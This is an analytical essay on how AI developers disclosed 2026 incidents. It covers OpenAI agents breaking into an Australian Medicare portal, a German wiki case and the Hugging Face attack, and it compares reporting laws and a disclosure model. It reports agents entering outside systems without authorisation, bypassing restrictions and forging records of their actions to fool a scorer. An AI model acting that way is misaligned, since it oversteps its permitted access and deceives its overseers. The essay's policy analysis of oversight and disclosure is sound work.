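OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on 11 August. Stone counts 54 days from the break-in to the discovery and another 30 to OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The second figure is a day too high because it mixes time zones. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. (The break-in likewise fell on 18 June in America and 19 June in Australia, so published totals differ by a day.)

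| Period in 2026 (American dates) | Days | Who knew about the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| 11 August to 9 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 9 to 23 September | 14 | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials |

The first 54 days are evidence of poor monitoring rather than concealment if OpenAI learned of the break-in on 11 August, but OpenAI is the only source for that date. The poor monitoring may have been avoidable. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had complained about the monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face attack, and that nobody acted on their warnings.

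The Australian government was partly responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. Services Australia's security team found the email on the afternoon of 11 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in in New York on 23 September.

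The agency therefore needed four days, including a weekend, to check OpenAI's claim after reading it. OpenAI took 29 days, though it had far more records to search and several possible victims to consider.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologizes and offers an explanation. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had waited because it wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate.

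OpenAI's account, when it came, was incomplete. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its later apology, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, it said that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". Between the two statements, officials repeated the first version in a briefing for their minister. OpenAI may have found evidence of the access after sending the email, or whoever wrote the email may have had a narrower meaning in mind.

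Either way, the extra weeks of checking had not produced an account that Australia could rely on. An incomplete warning in August would have served the agency better by allowing it to close the portal a month earlier. But the correction doesn't show that the checking was a pretence, because honest investigators who haven't finished also find things that contradict what they said before.

OpenAI had chances to raise the matter in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, met senior officials on 14 September. Hashim writes that neither seems to have mentioned the break-in, and that the first technical exchange with officials did not take place until 22 September.

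The first meeting, on 1 September, matters more because OpenAI had known about the break-in for three weeks by then and had told nobody in Australia. By the 14 September meeting, OpenAI had already emailed the agency, so O'Leary could not have kept the break-in from the government altogether, even if she knew about it. If Altman knew on 1 September, he withheld it from the deputy prime minister. If he didn't, the security team had failed to tell its chief executive about a break-in at a foreign government's health service. Marles said he did not know what Altman knew at the time, and nobody has published evidence either way.

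The choice of inbox is just as ambiguous. OpenAI had roughly 75 employees in Australia, according to a commercial directory that Stone cites, and had retained a lobbying firm with four registered lobbyists, so it could easily have called someone senior. But security teams routinely report software flaws to inboxes like this one, and the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It looks more like staff misjudged the incident than tried to bury it, particularly as Services Australia might never have noticed the break-in without the email.

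Jason Kwon apologised again on OpenAI's behalf at the parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and said it would support mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This claim is believable because Anthropic took three days with its first Claude incidents, but it is untested because the company had found no break-in at an Australian government website.

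An apology for reporting late is weak evidence about motive, because a company could offer it whether it had checked too carefully or had hoped to avoid attention.

### The reporting framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September, 36 days after the company had discovered the Medicare break-in. Any employee can flag a possible case of misbehaviour, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

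- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12;
- complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outside party, which have no fixed timetable.

If OpenAI had applied either of the first two limits to the Medicare case from the day of discovery, it would have published by 19 or 27 August. But the break-in affected another organisation, which put it on the third and slowest track. The six reports released with the framework came from the faster tracks, which Tom's Hardware points out would explain why the Medicare case was not among them. On the slowest track, OpenAI intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible", and outsiders can't easily tell when such a notice is overdue.

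It is reasonable to delay publishing a break-in if the victim hasn't repaired the flaw, because an announcement would tell other attackers where to look. This doesn't justify a delay in warning the victim, who has to make the repair. OpenAI's framework set firm targets for publishing incidents that stayed inside the company but none for warning the people whose systems its agents had entered.

OpenAI also has to decide which cases qualify for disclosure. Smalley and Greig report that its agents had downloaded statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and that OpenAI judged this to be below its disclosure threshold because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But according to IT-Online, the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. A security team would probably want to know about such an attempt even if it failed.

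The framework does reveal that OpenAI often delayed disclosure until it could put several cases into one report. OpenAI wrote that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Waiting to combine cases is not concealment, but it isn't needed to establish the facts either.

### The Australian review

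Albanese ordered a rapid review of the break-in, run by his own department with the country's cyber security and AI agencies. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The public therefore knows what the reviewers want to change, but not what they concluded about August. A criminal investigation is unlikely to provide an answer. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened one because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the agent broke no current law. The government, which has seen more of the evidence than anyone else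 outside OpenAI, has not disclosed its conclusions either.

### What OpenAI knew about the German wiki

The wiki case looks worse for OpenAI because outsiders exposed it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned weeks earlier that agents were using the site, but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. According to four people cited in the Reuters account, which NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, some investigators had wanted to examine such activity more widely, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

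OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation. That denies only part of the allegation, since other people were also said to have resisted. The company also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that attack. This is a fair answer to the charge that the report was incomplete, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki elsewhere.

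OpenAI also complained that it had not seen the researchers' report in advance, but if officials had known for weeks, the company could have said so without reading it. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the story appeared and called for more transparency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) notes that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

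According to Nolan, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Refusing to answer a direct question is harder to explain as honest checking than not volunteering information, though it matters whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the wiki when the question arrived. Nolan also reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before the story broke on 4 September, it was keeping the matter from the public but not from its regulator. A later date would suggest that the story had prompted the report.

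If the accounts given to Reuters are accurate, OpenAI was withholding the wiki incident. But the sources are anonymous, and the company says it acted in good faith.

### Why silence is hard to read

In both cases, outsiders eventually learned that there was something to ask about. Usually they see only that a developer has reported nothing, which could mean that nothing happened, that the developer hasn't looked, or that it is hiding something.

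Accounting researchers have studied the same difficulty in companies that may be withholding bad results. If everyone knew that every company had its results, silence would not protect any of them. The companies with the best results would publish, and the public would think less of the silent ones. The best of the silent companies would then publish to avoid suspicion, and this would continue until only the very worst had any reason to stay quiet.

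Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this process stops early if outsiders aren't sure whether a company has any information. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the argument in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). A simple version of it fits AI developers quite well.

Let x measure how well things have gone, from 0 (the worst possible incident) to 1 (nothing wrong), with every value equally likely. A developer learns x with probability p. If it does, it can publish the true value or say nothing. If it doesn't, it has to say nothing, and it can't prove that it doesn't know x.

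The public judges a silent developer by the average x among all silent developers, which we can call t. A developer that knows x will publish if x is above t, because the truth makes it look better than silence would. It will hide anything below t. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of developer. A share 1 − p of all developers know nothing, and their average x is 1/2. A share p × t know of something bad and are hiding it, and their average x is t/2. The average over both kinds has to equal t:

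**t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]**

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If we write s for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution simplifies to:

**t = s / (1 + s)**

The share of developers that stay silent is (1 − p) + p × t, which simplifies to s. Among these silent developers, the share hiding something is 1 − s.

| Chance that the developer knows (p) | Hides outcomes below (t) | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
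|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Anyone who accused a silent developer of concealment would be right about three times in ten at p = 0.5 and nine times in ten at p = 0.99. How strongly silence suggests concealment therefore depends on how closely the developer is known to watch its own systems.

The share of all developers that hide an incident is s(1 − s). It peaks at 25 per cent when p is 0.75, compared with 21 per cent when p is 0.5. Moderately better monitoring can therefore increase concealment, because more developers have something to hide while ignorance is still a believable excuse. Concealment declines only when monitoring is good enough to make that excuse weak.

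This harms honest developers. A developer that knows nothing has an average x of 0.5, but at p = 0.9 the public rates it at 0.24, the same as developers that are hiding something. It would benefit from being able to prove when it learned of an incident, for example with dated records that an outside party can check.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the public knows p. In practice people guess, and their different guesses explain part of the disagreement over 2026. Someone who thinks developers watch their agents closely will interpret silence as concealment, while someone else may assume the developer hasn't read the logs. OpenAI announced that it was reviewing runs going back to November 2025, which should raise everyone's estimate of p for that period and make any later silence about it more suspicious.

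The model also assumes that publishing itself carries no penalty and that nobody discovers a hidden incident later. Developers will hide more than the table shows if publishing brings lawsuits, and less if outsiders might expose and punish them. The model further assumes that a developer is equally likely to learn of a bad outcome and a good one, although an agent that crashes a server is easier to notice than one that copies a file.

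The largest omission is that developers can wait and decide again later. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (2011), by Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer, adds this option. In its model, bad news from elsewhere can prompt a company to release its own bad news at once, so these announcements cluster. OpenAI emailed Services Australia five days after the wiki story appeared. Nobody has shown that the story prompted the email, and the company may have finished its checks that week, but a developer that has just seen outsiders uncover one incident has good reason to expect them to find others.

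### When a party can lie

A developer in the model can hide the truth but can't state a falsehood. Real parties can, and the effect depends on the falsehood.

A developer can say, "We know of no incident," whether it really knows of none or is hiding one. If nobody can check the statement, it gives no more information than silence, and the threshold stays where it was.

A false report that everything went well does more damage. If nobody could test such reports, every developer would claim that x was 1, and the public would ignore the reports and go back to assuming an average of 0.5. Developers with a clean record would then have no way to show it. If outsiders can sometimes expose a false report, lying is worth the risk only if the chance of exposure is low enough to meet the condition set out earlier for false labels.

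For a party hiding an incident, silence is safer than a false account. If the incident comes out, a silent party can still claim that it didn't know, while one that published a false account also has to explain that account. Careful wording offers some of the same protection. If a company writes that its review "found no evidence" of something, it has described only the review, so a later discovery doesn't make the statement false.

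A party can stay silent only until somebody asks, as the Soviet government found after Sverdlovsk. Most people affected by the 2026 incidents had no deaths or damage to ask about, so developers rarely had to choose between admitting an incident and lying about it.

### Companies that hid cyberattacks

The best evidence on how organisations behave in this position comes from ordinary cyberattacks. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies had disclosed themselves with attacks that companies had withheld information about and outside sources had later discovered. They measured how far each company's share value fell in the month the attack became known.

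Companies' market value fell by about 3.6 per cent for withheld attacks and 0.7 per cent for disclosed ones. The researchers concluded that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones, as the disclosure model predicts. From the two market reactions, they also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40 per cent chance that one has occurred.

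The comparison has two weaknesses. Outsiders probably discover severe attacks more easily, so the withheld attacks in the sample may be worse than withheld attacks in general. Some of the larger fall may also be punishment for hiding the attack.

A company's incentive to hide an attack depends heavily on how much of the extra loss is punishment for hiding. If the two groups of attacks were equally severe, all of the extra loss was punishment, and a company lost less on average by hiding an attack whenever the chance of discovery was below 0.7/3.6, or about 19 per cent. If the extra loss came entirely from severity, investors did not punish hiding at all, and a company had nothing to lose by trying it, since being caught was no worse than disclosing the attack itself. The researchers' conclusion is closer to the second case.

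Nobody can repeat the study for AI incidents yet. Anthropic disclosed its first three Claude incidents itself, and outsiders exposed the wiki. The Medicare and Gemini cases fit neither group, because in each the developer told the victim but not the public, which heard about it from someone else.

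## What reporting rules leave undefined

A legal duty to report adds a penalty for staying silent, but it can also give developers an excuse, because they can argue that an incident fell outside the rule's definition. Whether a rule makes denial harder depends largely on its trigger, the fact that makes a report due. A trigger that depends on the developer knowing the cause is easy to dispute, because establishing the cause takes time and the developer usually holds the evidence.

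### Radiation and disease

Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state where the accident happened must then tell the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, what kind of accident it was, when it happened and where. It must also give the "assumed or established cause" as far as it knows it, so it cannot wait for an inquiry to finish.

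The convention does not define "radiological safety significance". The 2017 ruthenium cloud was harmless at the levels that monitoring stations measured abroad, so Russia could have admitted a release from Mayak and still argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. The duty also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

The International Health Regulations use a decision instrument, a short series of questions that a government answers about an event on its territory. Apart from four diseases that it must always report, it asks:

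- whether the effect on public health is serious;
- whether the event is unusual or unexpected;
- whether there is a significant risk of international spread;
- whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. An unknown cause makes a report more likely, because it is one of the signs that an event is unusual. A separate article requires states to share information about unexpected events "irrespective of origin or source". Under these rules, the Soviet Union would have had to report the Sverdlovsk outbreak whether it blamed meat or a laboratory. (The version in force in 1979 covered only a short list of diseases, and anthrax was not on it.)

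A government can still understate the event in its answers or delay the assessment that starts the 24-hour reporting period. But WHO can also ask the government to verify reports from doctors or the press, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

### The definition in three American states

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since followed with a law known as SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. All three require developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to report a "critical safety incident", which the laws define in the same way. It has four categories:

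- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer, under further conditions.

Whether a death is reportable can depend on its cause. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers and one patient dies. If the agent acted against its developer's intentions, the third category probably applies. If a user ordered the attack, the developer may say it never lost control of the agent, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Until the developer establishes the cause, it can truthfully say it doesn't know whether it has to report the death.

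California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so neither begins if the only evidence is in logs nobody has read. Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require a report to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

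### The Hugging Face attack, element by element

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena examined these conditions in July 2026, before the detailed reports came out.

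They thought OpenAI's agents might have met the condition on deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might just have been using every available means, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they did. The August investigation by METR and Redwood strengthens the case for deception because it found forged records of the agents' actions. A defence lawyer could still argue that the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, which OpenAI had not set up, rather than OpenAI.

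The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. The attack happened during an evaluation, but one designed to measure hacking skill on a set task. Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

They considered the condition on catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI. An intrusion with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of the mass casualties that the law describes.

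The law applies only if all the conditions are met. Suppose a lawyer estimates the chance that each condition is met as 0.7 for deception, 0.8 for the kind of evaluation and 0.6 for catastrophic risk. If these invented figures are independent, the chance that the law applies is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34. The developer could think that each condition was probably met and still conclude that it probably had no duty to report.

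Breaking into another company is not one of the conditions, so an agent that entered a hundred outside systems without deceiving its developer would fall outside the category. The agent in the Medicare portal may well fall outside it too. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the law, a developer is expected to know the answers before it reports, although a report is supposed to help find them.

### Serious incidents under EU law

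The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The reporting deadline depends on which part of the EU AI Act applies. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. After becoming aware of an incident, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. They must report even if a link between the system and the harm is only reasonably likely, and the first report may be incomplete.

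Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but does not give a number of days. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise a first report within two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when signatories learn that their model was involved, and they must report even if they only reasonably suspect that it caused the harm.

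It is uncertain whether the Hugging Face attack met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it did not clearly cause any of the four outcomes. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single agent causes a single failure. If hundreds of agents each do something minor, a developer could argue that none of them caused a serious incident.

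Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applied at all, because the main model in the attack was still in testing. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Critics of the Commission rely on the exemption. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

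No court has decided between the two readings. The Commission's reading better suits the purpose of a reporting law, since an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not anyone sells the model. Even under that reading, the notes that agents left on OpenAI's internal server would not have been reportable, and the Medicare break-in would be reportable only if it affected the EU market.

| Rule | What makes a report due | Must the cause be known? | Deadline | What starts the clock |
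|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | No | "Forthwith" | The accident |
| International Health Regulations | Two yes answers out of four, or one of four diseases | No, and an unknown cause favours reporting | 24 hours | The government's assessment |
| California | Three kinds of harm, or deception with conditions | Often | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery |
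| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | The same | Often | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge of the incident |
| EU, high-risk systems | Four kinds of serious harm | No, a likely link is enough | 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU, most powerful models | The same four, with cybersecurity breaches in dispute | No, under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Under the code, awareness of the model's involvement |
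| US–China channel | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |

If the Medicare break-in had qualified, OpenAI's discovery on 11 August would have made a report due by 16 August under the European code and by 26 August in California. Neither report would have gone to Services Australia. The nuclear convention requires a state to warn the countries in danger, but these AI rules send reports to a regulator and leave the victim to hear from the regulator, the developer or the press. (Data-breach laws may help, but usually only if the intruder reached personal data.)

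### What the European Commission did

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Fischer and Presta likewise write that the office opened an investigation. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a speech on 14 October only that the office had "sent Requests for Information".

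The step was a request for information, which Mondaq describes as a preliminary tool that the AI Office uses before formal proceedings. A separate EU regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for opening such proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the first actions were always requests and that investigations were also possible. Her wording suggests that no investigation was open at the time.

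The requests Virkkunen described in October may have been the first ones the AI Office sent, in August, the month it gained its enforcement powers. Those requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects she listed. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His date is more likely, because he works for a firm that represents AI providers before the office and because 29 August was a Saturday.

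The panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time specifically about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

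A question from a regulator leaves less room for denial than a general duty to report. A developer can stay silent about an incident because it thinks the definition doesn't apply, but if the office asks how many times its agents entered outside systems, the developer has to give a number, refuse or lie. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq. But the office has to know enough to ask, and according to Virkkunen, some of what it knew came from journalists. Hardwareluxx noted after the October reports that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

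### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Neither government said what an incident was in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they used different names for the technology. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents".

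US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the US-China AI incident channel as planned on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The governments have not published a start date either.

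Bessent said that each government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A government would then have to trace an agent before deciding whether to send a warning. If it found a stray agent of unknown origin in a Chinese network, it could say that it had nothing to report. It could use the same excuse for any open-weight model, since the operator could be anywhere.

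Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo expected that one would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Chan's test would produce fewer messages, but it would have kept most of the known incidents of 2026 out of the channel.

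The November meetings did not publicly settle any of this. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Neither government appears to have published a result.

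### A short notice first

The main remedy for unclear reporting triggers is to separate the warning from the explanation. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would distract people from containing an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and the full report later. Because a short notice takes little effort, the law could require one for a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have harmed nobody. The narrow definitions could then apply only to full reports.

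Such a notice would describe what had happened, when the sender learned of it and whose systems might be affected, without having to name a cause or accept blame. Similarly, according to act legal, the Commission does not treat filing its own reporting template as an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a developer about the regulator, but a victim could still use the facts in a lawsuit.

A notice establishes that the event happened and that the sender knew about it, which are two of the steps in the formula for what a developer loses by staying silent. The sender can still dispute the cause. Honest developers would also gain proof of when they learned of an incident.

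The first objection is that early notices will often be wrong. A false alarm costs the recipient time, but a late warning can cost it more. If q is the chance that the incident is real, c the cost of checking and b what an early warning saves when it is real, a notice is worth sending when:

**q × b > c**

Suppose checking for a break-in takes a possible victim's security staff 20 hours, and an early warning of a real one saves them 400 hours of later work. A warning is then worth sending whenever the probability of a break-in is above 20/400, or 5 per cent. If developers choose the threshold, they will wait until they are much surer, because reporting embarrasses them and saves work for somebody else. This is a reason for the law to set the threshold.

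Overload is the more serious objection. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring produces large numbers of alerts that people have to sort. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and confirmed four incidents, so if every flag had required a notice, a regulator would have received 2.3 million notices for each confirmed incident.

A workable trigger for reporting therefore has to come after the first alert but before the developer has established the cause. It could be the moment a reviewer finds good evidence that an agent entered, or tried to enter, an outside system without permission. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents, and a regulator could handle that many short notices. The trigger also has to cover reports from people, because monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people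 rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

The rule would also have to specify whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. For early notices, a sensible approach is to let a developer send one notice for a connected series of events and update it, so that an incident involving 700 agents does not require 700 notices. Including near misses, in which an agent tried and failed to get into a system, would add to the volume but give a regulator some warning before an attempt succeeded. Established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses.

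Arnold and Llerena identify a different danger. If a company must report only when its own risk assessment finds something, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. They recommend minimum standards for the assessments and note that periodic reports would reduce the pressure to rush one before a product launch.

False alarms between rival states could do more damage than those between companies. A message that an American AI agent may be inside a Chinese power grid could cause panic, especially since the two governments haven't agreed how to respond. But a Chinese operator that found the agent without any message would be just as afraid and would know less. A state could also abuse the reporting system by ordering an intrusion and then reporting it as a possible accident. Reporting it would make sense only after the attack had achieved its purpose, because a notice that looks honest has to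 tell the victim where to look, and the victim would then shut the agent out.

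## The cost of silence for AI, radiation and disease compared

A government or developer has little reason to send even a short notice if it expects to get away with silence. Its chances of that depend on whether outsiders can notice the event, trace it, classify it as reportable and show that the responsible party knew. The table gives a best guess for each step, with a range in brackets. The silent party is a government in the first two cases and a developer running its own model in the others.

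| Case | Noticed | Traced | Classified | Knowledge shown | All four | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor release | 0.98 (0.95–0.99) | 0.9 (0.8–0.95) | 0.9 (0.85–0.95) | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 0.40 (0.19–0.71) | 2.5 (1.4–5.2) |
| Outbreak of a new pathogen | 0.95 (0.8–0.99) | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 0.9 (0.8–0.95) | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 0.27 (0.08–0.51) | 3.7 (2–13) |
| AI incident inside the developer's network | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 0.9 (0.8–0.95) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.7 (0.4–0.9) | 0.016 (0.001–0.12) | 63 (8–1,000) |
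| AI incident that reaches a third party | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) | 0.03 (0.001–0.24) | 33 (4–830) |
| AI incident with visible mass harm | 0.98 (0.95–0.99) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 0.9 (0.7–0.95) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 0.26 (0.04–0.68) | 3.8 (1.5–25) |

The probabilities here are all judgements, and so are the figures calculated from them. "Noticed" covers only the first year. The last column is one divided by the probability that all four steps happen, and gives the penalty as a multiple of the loss from reporting now.

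If reporting an intrusion into another company cost a developer $10 million, staying silent would be cheaper unless the penalty for it was more than about $330 million. To deter silence about an AI incident with mass harm, the penalty needs to be roughly the same multiple of the reporting cost as for an outbreak. The two quieter kinds of AI incident need a multiple about ten times as large or more.

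### The evidence behind the guesses

Monitoring stations would almost certainly detect a large reactor release. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that the highest European reading from the 2017 ruthenium cloud was about 180,000 times the lowest. Some stations should therefore still have detected a release one thousandth of the size.

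WHO doesn't have to wait for a government to report an outbreak. Hamblion, Saad and colleagues explain in *Global public health intelligence* (2023) that WHO staff scan news, social media and official websites every day, and can check rumours through its presence in 147 countries, territories and areas. They can also report on an event while waiting for the government's answer. This is useful because governments are often slow. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* found evidence that, between 2006 and 2017, states in the Western Pacific answered only 8 of 13 verification requests within 24 hours. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports that delays continued in 2023.

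Health systems often notice outbreaks quickly. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that Thailand detected 85 per cent of events within seven days, but only 71 per cent of those involving dangerous or emerging diseases. Liberia detected 71 per cent of all its events within seven days, and then notified its own authorities within a day in 98 per cent of cases, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*. These figures exclude outbreaks that nobody recorded, and telling a domestic authority is easier than telling the world. The table therefore gives a slightly lower chance of noticing a new pathogen than of noticing a reactor release.

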